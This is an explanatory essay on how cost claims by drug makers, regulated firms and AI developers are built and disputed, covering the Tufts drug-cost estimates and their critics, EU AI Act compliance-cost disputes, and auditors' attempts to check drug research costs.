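# Disputed cost claims in the drug industry, environmental regulation and green spending, and their lessons for AI safety spending

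## What kinds of cost claim do companies make, and why are they hard to check?

A cost claim is a statement by a company or industry about what an activity cost, what it will cost, or what share of the company's resources it takes up. Drug makers make such claims about new medicines, manufacturers about proposed pollution rules, and all kinds of firms about their green projects. Governments use these figures when they regulate prices, write rules and fund research. AI developers, the companies that build systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make claims about what regulation would cost them and about their safety spending. Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power ("compute") that they say they devote to making their systems safe.

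These claims are hard to check because the evidence is in the company's private accounts. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* describes this as a drawback of paying for vaccine research up front: the government "cannot observe the innovator's private costs" and may pay more than it needs to. Opening the accounts would help, but it wouldn't settle everything, because people can honestly calculate different totals from the same invoices.

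### Who gains from which error

A drug maker's claim looks backwards, to what a medicine cost to develop. The company gains if the figure is too high, since it can cite the cost of research when it defends its prices or resists price controls. Insurers and governments that buy the drug gain if the figure is too low. (The Congressional Budget Office rejects one common form of the argument. Once a company has spent the money, it sets whatever price earns the most, and past research costs don't enter into it. Expected costs do influence which drugs a company decides to develop, so the figure still matters to policy.)

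The office reports estimates of the average cost per new drug that run from less than $1 billion to more than $2 billion, and the industry's best-known number is $2.6 billion. Such figures are hard to check partly because "cost" has two meanings. Out-of-pocket cost is the money a company spends. Capitalised cost adds the return that investors gave up while their money was in the project, often for a decade or more. If a company spends $100 million and waits ten years for its first sale, the capitalised cost is about $197 million if investors could have earned 7% a year elsewhere, and about $259 million if they could have earned 10%. Only about 12% of drugs that enter clinical trials reach the market, so an average that includes failures also adds the cost of roughly seven failed drugs to each success.

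A company's claim about the cost of a proposed rule is an ex ante estimate, a forecast made before the rule takes effect. An ex post estimate is a measurement made after firms have complied. Firms that oppose a rule gain from a high forecast, because it may win them a weaker rule, a delay or an exemption, while the regulator gains from a low one. According to the 1980 article *Truth in Regulatory Budgeting*, the two sides' estimates for health, safety and environmental rules often differed by a factor of five or ten. Some of that gap could arise without bad faith, because the forecasts often covered technology that engineers had not yet developed.

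Companies sometimes prefer low cost estimates, contrary to the usual assumption. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives several examples. If a government plans to charge a fee for each unit of pollution, firms do better to understate the cost of cleaning up, because a regulator who thinks cleaning is cheap will set a low fee. A firm may also welcome a rule that hurts its rivals more than it hurts the firm. The chemical company du Pont owned patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, and so may have seen a phase-out as a chance to gain market share. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) models a version of this, in which a firm with an advantage in clean technology does more than the law requires to show the government that compliance is cheap and so bring on tougher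 rules.

Companies also make claims about money spent on a good cause. Reporting a high figure for green or safety spending helps a firm win trust from customers, investors, employees and officials. Hardly anyone except the firm's critics gains from a low figure, and they have no access to the accounts. Trust can also help a firm win concessions from officials. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models firms facing the threat of stricter disclosure rules and finds that they "voluntarily" disclose more, mostly just enough to prevent the rules.

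AI developers can benefit when safety looks expensive to legislators drafting a law, and also when their own safety effort looks large to the public. OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor to argue against a patchwork of state AI rules, and said of compliance burdens that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It had earlier pledged 20% of the compute it had secured at the time to safety research.

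But developers don't always want a high cost estimate. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI on the same day in December 2026. A company that wants a rule has reason to call it affordable. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) noted that big US labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage. If the rules would restrict those rivals more, the labs are in the same situation as du Pont. A reader who knows who made a claim knows which errors to look for, but still has to check whether the claim contains them.

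### Four choices behind any figure

Imagine a factory that must cut its soot. It buys a filter unit for $1,000,000, and the unit also recovers heat from the exhaust, which saves $30,000 of fuel a year for ten years. Installing it stops production for a week and takes up managers' time, at a cost of $300,000. The factory's old filter was worn out, and the owner would have bought a plain replacement for $400,000 anyway. What did the soot rule cost? (Ignore interest for simplicity.)

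| | A firm fighting the rule | An agency defending it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the unit | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Lost production and managers' time | $300,000 | left out |
| Replacement the owner would have bought anyway | not deducted | −$400,000 |
| Fuel saved over ten years | not deducted | −$300,000 |
| **Cost of the rule** | **$1,300,000** | **$300,000** |

Two cost estimates can differ without either containing a false entry, first because they may count different things. Lost production is a real cost, but Harrington and colleagues found that US agencies left disrupted production and diverted management attention out of their forecasts, mainly because they lacked credible data. An agency that leaves these out will produce a low estimate even if its staff are honest.

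The next choice is the baseline, meaning what the firm would have spent or done anyway, which nobody can observe. Analysts who estimate costs before a rule takes effect have to model the world both with and without it, and those who estimate costs afterward still have to model the world without it. Harrington and colleagues conclude that any baseline is somewhat arbitrary, because it rests on the analyst's beliefs about what would have happened.

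The third choice is how to divide joint costs, since the unit both cleans the air and saves fuel. The agency in the table treats the fuel saving as a negative cost. US regulators did the same with car emission standards, crediting the rules with the fuel economy that computerised fuel injection brought. A firm writing a green report might instead book all or half of the $1,000,000 as spending on clean air. Measurement can't settle the split, so it takes a rule that everyone accepts. AI developers face a severe form of this problem. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, observes that outsiders can detect and count compute but find it harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and that legitimate safety work can also improve capabilities. He also quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that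 it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use.

The last choice is the denominator, the total the firm divides the spending by. Say the factory's owner has $100 million a year in sales and $10 million in capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as plants and machines). The filter unit is then 10% of capital expenditure or 1% of sales. A reader who sees only "10% of our investment goes to clean air" can't work out the share of sales.

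All four choices turned up in one dispute over the EU's AI Act, which puts its main duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said the proposed law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The figure drew on a study that the research institute CEPS and two partners had done for the European Commission. CEPS objected and reconstructed the calculation in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Mueller had apparently multiplied all AI investment by 17%, CEPS's estimate of how much compliance adds to the cost of an AI system.

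CEPS thought that denominator was far too big, because it had assumed in its study that only 10% of AI systems would fall under the costly requirements. If spending is spread evenly across systems, correcting this alone cuts €31 billion to about €3 billion. CEPS also thought the baseline was wrong, because the 17% applied only to a company that met none of the requirements already. Most companies do some of what the law requires, such as checking that a system is accurate, as ordinary good practice.

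The two sides also disagreed about what to count. Mueller said his figure included the cost of a quality management system, a formal set of procedures that is expensive to set up. Commission staff, quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), replied that including it would be "misleading", since most companies that make AI systems already have one. This is also a joint-cost question, because such a system serves the whole business, not only compliance with the AI Act. I would not treat CEPS as neutral here, since it was defending its own work for the Commission, but it conceded that one could reasonably argue for higher or lower costs than it had estimated.

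A cost claim can depend almost entirely on an unstated baseline. In November 2025 CCIA, a technology trade group that, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). The paper claims that the US government would gain about $600 billion by 2035 if Congress blocked state AI laws, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue. To get the tax figure, CCIA took a forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035 and attributed the entire gain to blocking those laws. This assumes that AI would otherwise add nothing to output for ten years, but CCIA argues only that adoption would "slow significantly". If state laws would reduce the gain by a tenth, the tax figure falls to $56 billion.

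### When spending is evidence of sincerity

People often read spending as proof that a company means what it says. This reasoning comes from signalling theory, which holds that an act is persuasive when it would be too expensive for someone insincere. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the theory to governments' AI policy. A pledge is credible when the party making it would lose political standing, reputation or money by backing down.

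The reasoning works only if the audience can see the cost, and outsiders usually can't see what a company spends. Suppose one developer spends $100 million on safety and another spends $10 million, and each announces $100 million. The announcements are identical and cost the same to make, so an outsider can't tell from them which developer spent more. The spending itself is persuasive only if somebody can confirm its size or punish a false report of it. This problem doesn't arise in Denicolò's model, because the government can see the firm's overcompliance directly and infers from it that costs are low.

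The standard remedy is assurance, in which an independent accountant or verifier gives a formal opinion on whether a reported figure follows stated rules. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), from the body that sets international auditing standards, distinguishes two levels. Reasonable assurance, the level of a normal financial audit, ends in a positive opinion that the information follows the rules in all material respects. Limited assurance is substantially weaker, because the verifier does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a problem.

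Both levels require the company to be using suitable criteria already, such as a recognised reporting framework. An accountant could confirm that the factory paid $1,000,000 and that it followed its published method for dividing the cost between clean air and fuel. That confirmation doesn't help if the criteria allow a bad method. For safety spending, somebody would first have to write down what counts as safety.

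### "The industry figure was inflated"

Companies have incentives to overstate costs, but I think it would be a mistake to cut every industry figure by some customary fraction, because the direction and cause of the error vary from case to case. Harrington and colleagues compared forecasts with later measurements for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 and too low for 6. These were the regulators' own forecasts, so the result is little direct evidence about industry's honesty, but it shows that a forecast can be too high even when the forecaster has no wish to alarm anyone. The researchers attributed much of the excess to inventions that nobody foresaw and to mistakes about how much pollution the rules would remove. In the du Pont case, early estimates of the cost of the phase-out were also too high, even though a major producer may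 have stood to gain from it.

People can call the same cost forecast too high, accurate or too low by choosing a different unit. In one of their invented cases, a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each. Instead, 200 plants spend $100,000 each, and because they were cleaner to begin with, they remove a third less pollution than forecast. The regulator overestimated the cost per plant by a factor of two, got the total of $20 million right, and underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed ($2,666 forecast, $4,000 actual).

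Later evidence doesn't always resolve such disputes, and governments don't wait for it. The Commission dismissed the €31 billion estimate as "flawed", Tech Monitor reported, but the think tank stood by it. The EU settled the policy question by adopting the AI Act in 2024, when the estimates were still only forecasts. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both still cite the disputed compliance costs of up to 17% and up to €400,000, and neither passage mentions that the 17% assumes a company starting from nothing. CEPS suspected that Mueller had reached €400,000 by adding CEPS's top estimate for setting up a new quality management system, €330,000, to a year's maintenance at €71,400.

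## Why did estimates of the cost of a new drug run from $43 million to $2.6 billion?

The best-known estimates of what it costs to develop a medicine come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a university research centre that drug companies partly fund. Its economists put the average at $231 million in 1991, $802 million in 2003 and $2,558 million in 2014, which their press release rounded to $2.6 billion. Two academic critics, Light and Warburton (2011), arrived at $43 million in *Demythologizing the high costs of pharmaceutical research*. They did no survey of their own, but took the figures behind the $802 million estimate and counted them differently. The gap between $43 million and $2.6 billion therefore comes from choices about what to count, together with inflation and a later set of drugs.

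### How Tufts builds its estimate

A drug company can't look up what one new drug cost, because it pays for many drugs at once and most of them fail. Tufts starts by asking companies what they spent on individual drugs. For the $802 million estimate, DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski (2003), in *The price of innovation*, sent a confidential survey to 24 companies. Twelve agreed to take part and ten supplied usable data. The economists took a random sample of these firms' drugs and asked what each had cost in each phase of testing. The final sample had 68 drugs, all new active substances that the companies had developed themselves and first tested in people between 1983 and 1994.

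Human testing has three phases. Phase 1 looks for safe doses in a small group, usually of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tries the drug on patients, sometimes several hundred, and phase 3 can involve thousands. The economists picked extra drugs that had got far in testing, because costs vary most in the later stages. They weighted the answers so that the mix of early failures, late failures and successes matched the mix among all 538 drugs in the centre's database that met their criteria.

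The next step charges the failures to the successes, and the last one turns the out-of-pocket cost into a capitalised cost. For each phase the calculation is:

cost per approved drug = (S ÷ p) × (1 + r)ᵗ

Here S is the spending on each drug that enters the phase, p is the chance that such a drug wins approval, r is the cost of capital (the yearly return investors could have earned elsewhere), and t is the number of years until approval. Adding the phases gives the total.

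Suppose a company spends $20 million on phase 1 trials of each drug, and 13.8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 win approval. It has to test about seven drugs in phase 1 to get one approved, so the phase 1 cost per approved drug is $20 million ÷ 0.138, or $145 million. If approval comes eight years later, that grows to $249 million at 7% a year and to $322 million at 10.5%, a difference of $73 million with no change in what the company spent.

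Tufts spreads the spending evenly over each phase, because the last dollar of a trial is spent closer to approval than the first. In the most recent study, phase 1 began about eight years before approval. An average phase 1 dollar grew to $1.96 by approval, while a dollar spent on the first day would have grown to about $2.24.

That study is *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), the journal version of the 2014 estimate. It covers 106 drugs from ten companies. The table below rearranges its results to fit the formula, in millions of 2013 dollars.

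| Stage | Spending per drug entering | Chance of approval | Out of pocket, per approved drug | Capitalised at 10.5%, per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human testing | – | – | 430 | 1,098 |
| Phase 1 | 25.3 | 11.8% | 214 | 419 |
| Phase 2 | 58.6 | 19.9% | 295 | 479 |
| Phase 3 | 255.4 | 56.1% | 456 | 561 |
| **Total (rounded)** | | | **1,395** | **2,558** |

Testing a drug in phase 3 costs ten times as much as testing it in phase 1. Per approved drug, phase 3 costs only about twice as much, because many of the drugs tested in phase 1 fail before reaching phase 3.

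The $430 million for work before human testing is an inference, because companies can't tie much of their early laboratory work to a particular drug. The economists asked for yearly spending totals, allowed for a lag of about five years between laboratory work and the resulting trials, and found that 30.8% of spending on new drugs came before human testing. They then scaled up the trial costs to match that share. Companies wait longest for a return on this early spending, so it makes up 31% of the cash cost but 43% of the capitalised cost. This may also be the least reliable part of the estimate. In the 2003 study, companies' reported spending on basic research varied so much that DiMasi and colleagues suspected firms were classifying their laboratory costs differently.

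The method has changed little since *Cost of innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Hansen and colleagues, 1991), so the three studies are fairly comparable after adjusting for inflation.

| | 1991 study | 2003 study | 2016 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Drugs | 93 | 68 | 106 |
| First tested in people | 1970–1982 | 1983–1994 | 1995–2007 |
| Chance of approval from phase 1 | 23% | 21.5% | 11.8% |
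| Cost of capital, per year | 9% | 11% | 10.5% |
| Out-of-pocket cost | $114 million | $403 million | $1,395 million |
| Capitalised cost | $231 million | $802 million | $2,558 million |
| Dollars of | 1987 | 2000 | 2013 |

In 2013 dollars, the 2003 estimate of $802 million becomes $1,044 million, so the real increase between the last two studies was 145%. DiMasi and colleagues tested each cause by changing one input at a time. Higher cash spending on trials alone would have raised the 2003 estimate by 82.5%, and the higher failure rate alone by 47%. Changes in the cost of capital and the length of development would each have lowered it slightly. Tufts CSDD's *Cost to Develop and Win Marketing Approval for a New Drug* (2014), the press release announcing the result, divided the $2,558 million into $1,395 million that companies spent and $1,163 million in expected returns that investors gave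 up during development.

The same release gives a larger figure of $2,870 million, which covers research over the drug's whole life. Companies go on studying a drug after approval. They test it on other diseases, develop new doses and formulations, and monitor the long-term side effects that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, requires them to follow. Tufts estimated this work at $466 million per drug. Because it states every cost as of the approval date, it compounds earlier spending forward and discounts later spending back, and the $466 million shrinks to $312 million. Adding that to $2,558 million gives $2,870 million. (One printing of the 2016 abstract has $2,588 million for the main figure, which is a misprint.)

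### Were the companies' answers right?

In *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, Light and Warburton (2005) raised six objections to the $802 million estimate. DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski (2005) answered them in a paper with the same title, in the same issue of the *Journal of Health Economics*. Half of the exchange was about whether the survey data were accurate and typical.

Light and Warburton's basic complaint was that outsiders couldn't see the accounts, so readers couldn't know what each company had counted as research. The data went back to 1980, and several firms had since merged or changed their accounting systems. Companies also gain from a high figure, probably knew how people would use the survey, and could overstate their costs without anyone noticing.

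DiMasi and colleagues replied that differences in accounting should make the estimate noisier without pushing it up or down. That is true if the differences are random, but not if most firms make the same mistake, such as charging general overheads to research. Tufts asked firms about this mistake and reduced the figures of two that said their research budgets included unrelated corporate overheads. This check still relies on firms to answer honestly.

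The stronger part of the reply is a set of cross-checks. In one, independent data on the size of clinical trials, together with medical inflation, implied that trial costs had grown 11.4% a year between the 1991 and 2003 studies, close to the survey's 11.8%. This check would miss an exaggeration of the same proportion in both studies. Other checks used the companies' total research spending and are better evidence of the level of costs. In the 2016 version, Tufts calculated that its estimate would account for 57% of one year's research spending reported by members of PhRMA, the US industry's trade association. A figure above 100% would have meant the estimate was impossible, because companies would have spent more on new drugs than on all their research.

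Tufts ran a similar test on the surveyed companies. Their reported totals never exceeded the research spending in their audited accounts, and Tufts's estimate accounted for 51% to 94% of what they said they spent, depending on the assumptions. These results make a wild exaggeration implausible but don't rule out a moderate one. The test also can't detect costs that a company wrongly includes in its research total.

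Light and Warburton complained that some trials run after approval are really marketing, meant to familiarise doctors with a new drug. DiMasi and colleagues replied that marketing departments pay for such trials, and that a company would be in serious trouble if it booked them as research. The tax authorities would object because companies claim tax credits for research, and the company could also face securities regulators and shareholder lawsuits for misleading investors.

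This argument is good for the published total but much weaker for the survey, where companies divided the total among particular drugs and phases. A firm could have assigned extra costs to the sampled drugs and still filed a correct tax return. The comparison with total spending limits how far every firm could have done this, but the gap between 51% and 94% means some of it was possible.

Light and Warburton also objected that, although the drugs were a random sample, the firms had volunteered, and those with high costs may have been more willing to take part. DiMasi and colleagues answered that the firms that declined had cited the work involved, especially where a merger or a new accounting system made old records hard to retrieve. They also showed that the ten participating firms resembled the industry in several ways. The firms worked on a nearly identical mix of diseases, 22.2% of their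 drugs succeeded against 21.5% overall, and their research spending grew at about the industry's rate. But nobody could compare cost per drug, the figure in dispute, because only the participating firms had supplied it. Tufts' simulations put the 2003 figure between $684 million and $936 million 95% of the time, but that range doesn't address the objection because the simulations assume honest answers from typical firms.

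The critics also attacked the centre's funding. In 2005 they noted that it received significant unrestricted grants from drug companies, and by 2011 they were calling its researchers "industry-supported economists". The 2016 paper discloses such grants from drug and biotechnology firms but reports no outside funding for the study itself. Industry grants don't make an estimate wrong, and the cross-checks are some evidence regardless of who ran them, but the grants are a good reason to want someone else to repeat the work from the raw data. Nobody else could, because the company figures were proprietary. Tufts CSDD says that in 2015 it posted a letter of questions about its method from a patients' group, the Union for Affordable Cancer Treatment, with a detailed reply.

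### What should the figure include?

The rest of the 2005 exchange was mostly about definitions. Light and Warburton pointed out that Tufts had studied only new substances that companies developed in-house. By their count, these made up about 22% of the new drugs the FDA approved, and they were the most expensive kind. They later wrote that the president of Merck had presented the result to the press in 2001 as the cost "per new drug", and people kept using that description.

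DiMasi and colleagues answered that they had said clearly what they sampled, and that most of the other approvals aren't new drugs in the ordinary sense but new formulations or combinations of existing medicines, or versions from new manufacturers. Of those approved from 2001 to 2003, 53% involved a drug that had first reached the market more than 14.5 years earlier. In 43% of cases the applicant had no link to the company that developed the original. Including these approvals in the average would understate the cost of developing a new substance. Tufts has the stronger argument if the question is what a new medicine costs to develop, but the critics were right that people quoted the figure publicly without stating which drugs it covered.

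One factual dispute was over a ratio in the 1991 study. Light and Warburton cited it as evidence that a self-developed drug costs 3.7 times as much as one licensed from another firm. DiMasi and colleagues said the critics had misread the ratio, which counted only what the buyer of a licensed drug spent after the purchase and left out the seller's earlier spending on discovery and early trials. On their reading, licensed drugs may cost about as much as self-developed ones once both firms' spending is included.

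The dispute over government subsidies was also partly factual. Light and Warburton thought that Tufts had failed to subtract public money from the companies' costs. DiMasi and colleagues replied that their data covered only private spending, and that government grants had averaged 0.2% of the trade association's reported research spending from 1978 to 2000. Taxpayers do pay for much of the basic science done in universities and public laboratories, but the estimate never included that spending. Including it would raise the cost to society but not the cost to companies.

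The largest disagreement over definitions in the 2005 exchange was about tax. Companies deduct research spending from their taxable profits, so at a 35% tax rate each $100 of research saves them $35 of tax. Light and Warburton wanted to subtract this saving. DiMasi and colleagues had deliberately reported pre-tax costs, partly because changes in tax rates would obscure the trend in real costs. They also denied that the deduction is a subsidy, since a tax on profits has to allow for costs. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research and earns $100 million from the resulting drug. It has made no profit and owes no tax. If we count only the after-tax research cost of $65 million but still count the full $100 million of sales, the company appears to have made $35 million, so after-tax costs should be compared only with after-tax sales.

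Real tax advantages exist but are smaller. DiMasi and colleagues found that research tax credits were worth about 2% of research spending at large drug companies. Companies also benefit from deducting research spending immediately, whereas they would have to spread deductions for a factory over many years. The 2016 study estimated that these advantages together were worth no more than a sixth of industry research spending, and perhaps much less.

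Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, had used the tax argument in *Rx R&D Myths* (2001). DiMasi and colleagues described two methods in that report. One took the out-of-pocket cost from the 1991 study, ignored the cost of capital and subtracted corporate income tax. At a 35% tax rate, this reduces $114 million to about $74 million in 1987 dollars. DiMasi and colleagues observed that anyone who accepts this result also accepts the Tufts data, because the calculation starts from them.

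The other method didn't depend on Tufts. Public Citizen divided the trade association's research spending by the number of drug applications the FDA approved. That could have been a real test of the survey, but the two halves of the fraction didn't match. The spending came from the association's members and left out many relevant costs. The approvals included reformulations and generic makers' products, many of them from companies that weren't in the spending figures. A small numerator over a large denominator gives a low cost. Light and Warburton nevertheless cited Public Citizen's report among others when they wrote that Tufts' figure was two to four times as high as other estimates. (The Tufts side had friendly comparisons too. The Boston Consulting Group had put the cost at $880 million, but partly on the basis of interviews with industry executives.)

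In 2011, Light and Warburton argued that the cost of capital, which they called profits forgone, is sensible for a company to consider when choosing projects but unreasonable to charge to patients and governments. They wrote that a drug company has to do research to stay in business and pays for it out of current sales. They added that the industry can't treat research as an ordinary expense for tax purposes and as a long-term investment when justifying prices. If a cost of capital belonged in the estimate at all, they preferred the 3% rate that US government guidelines recommend.

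DiMasi and colleagues had replied in 2005 that opportunity costs hardly need defending in an economics journal, and that readers who reject them can use the out-of-pocket figure, which every Tufts study reports. Someone who wants to know whether investors will pay for the next drug needs to include the cost of capital, at the rate those investors demand, but someone who only wants to know how much cash a company spent can leave it out. By the 2016 study's own figures, its estimate of $2,558 million would fall to $1,653 million at a rate of 3% and rise to $3,344 million at 15%.

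### From $43 million to $2.6 billion in six steps

Light and Warburton reached $43 million by applying nearly all of these objections to the $403 million out-of-pocket cost that Tufts had reported in 2003. They halved it to account for tax savings, which gave $201 million. They replaced the mean with the median, which by their calculation was 74% as large, and got $149 million. Then they spread the cost over every kind of approved product. In the surveyed firms, self-developed new substances took 74.9% of research spending but made up 21.8% of approvals, so they put the average cost of a product of any kind at $43.4 million. They left out the cost of capital, which at 5% a year would have raised the result to $59.4 million.

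Running their steps backwards, and then adding inflation and the later drugs, leads all the way to the 2016 figure.

| Change | Result | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Light and Warburton's figure, 2000 dollars | $43.4 million | |
| Count only new substances developed in-house | $149 million | 3.4 |
| Use the mean instead of the median | $201 million | 1.35 |
| Stop deducting tax savings | $403 million | 2 |
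| Add the cost of capital at 11% | $802 million | 2 |
| Convert to 2013 dollars | $1,044 million | 1.3 |
| Use drugs first tested in 1995–2007 | $2,558 million | 2.45 |

The $43 million figure is much narrower than the headline suggests. It is roughly what a large company typically spends per approved product of any kind, including new versions of old drugs, after tax and without the cost of capital during development. For licensed drugs, it leaves out whatever the original developer spent, an omission that DiMasi and colleagues had objected to six years earlier.

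Two of the steps look weak. One is the 50% tax saving, which Light and Warburton called a reasonable guess. They put the ordinary deduction at about 39% for the period and reached 50% partly by adding the benefits of making drugs in tax havens. Those benefits reduce the tax on selling drugs, so it isn't obvious why they should be subtracted from the cost of research.

The median is a stranger choice because, although it describes a typical drug well, it can't be used to add up a budget. If four drugs cost $10 million each and a fifth costs $110 million, the median is $10 million and the company has spent $150 million. Multiplying the median by five gives $50 million, only a third of that. A figure that includes failures has to be a mean, because its purpose is to divide the total cost among the drugs that succeed.

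Light and Warburton seem to have expected skepticism about their $43 million estimate. They wrote that analysts could reach it by reasonable arguments, just as company-supported analysts could reach $802 million, and they urged readers to ask where the data for any estimate come from. Their figure shows how much the definitions matter, but it is a much less useful estimate of what a new medicine costs than the $403 million they started from.

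### What access to the accounts could have settled

An independent auditor with the survey data could have settled several of the factual disputes. The auditor could have traced the costs of the 68 drugs to invoices and payrolls, and seen whether companies had charged marketing or legal fees to research. The auditor could also have counted the patients in the trials. Light and Warburton cited an FDA finding that trials of 185 new drugs tested between 1995 and 1999 had involved an average of 2,667 people per drug, about half the 5,303 in Tufts' sample. Tufts cited other counts of more than 5,500 for overlapping years. With the records, the auditor could also have explained why trials in the sample seemed to cost $23,572 per person when the National Institutes of Health reported $3,861 for 1993.

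Other factual questions could not be answered from the Tufts files alone. Checking whether the ten firms had unusually high costs would require the books of the 14 that supplied nothing usable. The full cost of a licensed drug is split between the accounts of two companies. No accounts show how much early laboratory work belongs to a given drug, since the companies themselves often don't know, so that share has to be set by a rule for dividing joint costs.

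An audit of the companies' answers would not have resolved the differences in definition. If it had found that companies overstated every cost by a quarter, the $802 million estimate would have fallen to about $640 million, and Light and Warburton's, which rests on the same answers, to about $35 million. The first would still have been 18 times the second.

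## What happened when outsiders tried to check drug costs?

Drug makers came close to a government audit of their research costs once, when Congress's auditors demanded the records in 1974 and the companies fought them in court until 1983. Most outsiders since then have worked without access to company records, using the Tufts survey data, companies' published accounts and public records of clinical trials. Some governments have made companies report costs, usually in confidence.

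### The auditors' decade in court

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, proposed a study of drug makers' costs and profits in 1972. The companies turned it down because GAO couldn't protect the confidentiality of their data. Six of them later helped with a background study, and in 1974 GAO proposed a second phase that would cover costs. It agreed at first to keep the figures for individual companies and drugs anonymous. Senators Gaylord Nelson and Edward Kennedy and their staffs insisted on publication, and the companies refused to continue.

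GAO then turned to the companies' contracts to supply medicines to the military and the Veterans' Administration. A 1951 law required such contracts to let GAO examine a contractor's "directly pertinent" records. GAO demanded the cost records, and five of the six companies sued. Hoffmann-La Roche settled, apparently on terms that never became public. The courts disagreed about research costs. Federal judges issued ten decisions between 1977 and 1983, according to *Pharmaceutical R&D* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised Congress.

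The U.S. Supreme Court settled the conflict in *Bowsher v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (1983). Merck had sold medicines to the government under four fixed-price contracts, at prices that mostly followed its public catalogue. The Court ruled that GAO could see Merck's records of direct costs, meaning the costs of a particular product, such as ingredients, labour and factory overheads. GAO could not see records of research, marketing, distribution or administration costs unless Merck had assigned those costs to the contract.

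Justice O'Connor's opinion relied on the word "directly". The original bill covered all "pertinent" records. Representative Hoffman, who opposed the bill, proposed adding "directly" to limit what he called "snooping", and the sponsor didn't object. The government argued that research costs were directly pertinent because Merck paid for research partly with money it earned from the contracts. The Court replied that a company pools all its revenue, so this argument would let the government inspect almost every record a contractor has, including records of purchases for unrelated products, and "directly" would have no effect.

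The justices then weighed GAO's need to detect waste against the contractor's privacy. Direct costs strongly influence price, and the records of them concern the product the government bought. Research costs probably influence price too, but accountants can only divide them among products by "somewhat arbitrary" rules, and inspecting the records would expose much of the company's private business. Under a cost-plus contract, in which the government reimburses the contractor's costs, GAO's need to see research records would outweigh the contractor's privacy, because the company would be claiming its research costs from the government.

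Justice White objected that this allowed a company to limit GAO's access through its choice of accounting method. The majority answered that GAO had no right to see records of indirect costs, so access to any that a company had divided among its products was a "windfall" for the auditors. That answers the legal point, but White was right about the incentive, because a company that never splits its research budget by drug has no research records that GAO can inspect.

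The ruling let GAO check only the records of direct costs, which the government estimated might be as little as 9% of a medicine's price. The Office of Technology Assessment called such access "virtually useless as an auditing tool".

Congress could have changed this, and Merck accepted that it had the power to make contractors disclose all their cost records as a condition of doing business with the government. Congress had once given GAO broad access for a single study of profits in the defence industry. A congressional committee could also have subpoenaed the research costs. The agency's legal review found that courts rarely interfere with a subpoena that relates to possible legislation, and that a company can't defeat one by claiming business confidentiality, though it can prolong the negotiations. By 1993 no committee had used this power to get drug makers' research costs.

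### An expert review without the accounts

A House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study drug research, and the agency tested Tufts' 1991 estimate of the cost per approved drug. In 1990 dollars, the estimate was $259 million, or $127 million before adding the cost of capital. OTA couldn't inspect the companies' accounts. It interviewed their managers, reanalysed data that Tufts supplied and looked for other evidence that might contradict the Tufts survey.

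In one test, OTA compared the survey with the industry's total spending, as Tufts later did in its own cross-checks. OTA assigned $127 million to every drug that US companies discovered themselves and brought to approval between 1979 and 1989, and spread the money over earlier years using Tufts' timeline. The total for 1977 came out 5% below the trade association's figure. OTA used 1977 because in any other year some of the spending would have gone to drugs approved outside that period. The test was only partly independent, because Tufts supplied both the timeline and the estimate of how much the industry spent on drugs of this kind. OTA concluded only that the Tufts results were consistent with one another.

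The economist Steven Wiggins made a more independent estimate from industry totals, without surveying individual drugs. He put the cash cost at $75 million per drug. An older survey by Ronald Hansen, later a co-author of the Tufts studies, had put it at $65.5 million for drugs first tested between 1963 and 1975. The comparison suggests that Hansen's survey didn't exaggerate, but it doesn't directly test the 1991 survey, for which OTA had no comparable independent study.

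The two surveys implied that the cash cost of a drug had nearly doubled in real terms within about seven years, and OTA checked whether that was plausible. It asked companies how many people had taken part in trials of three types of drug. The average for antimicrobials, such as antibiotics, rose from 1,885 for drugs approved in 1978–83 to 3,461 for those approved in 1986–90. The average rose from 1,791 to 2,485 for blood pressure drugs and from 3,036 to 3,575 for anti-inflammatory drugs. The industry employed about 12,000 scientists and other professionals in 1977 and almost 29,000 in 1989, while salaries barely changed after inflation.

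An OTA contractor also surveyed laboratories that test drugs on animals. The cost of one kind of short toxicity test in dogs rose from $2,300 in 1980 to between $22,000 and $51,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. All of this evidence is consistent with a rapid rise in costs, but it doesn't show whether the starting level was right.

OTA concluded that the survey gave a "reasonably accurate" picture of average cash costs for drugs first tested in people between 1970 and 1982. It also described the estimates more cautiously, as imprecise and potentially biased but "not grossly overestimated".

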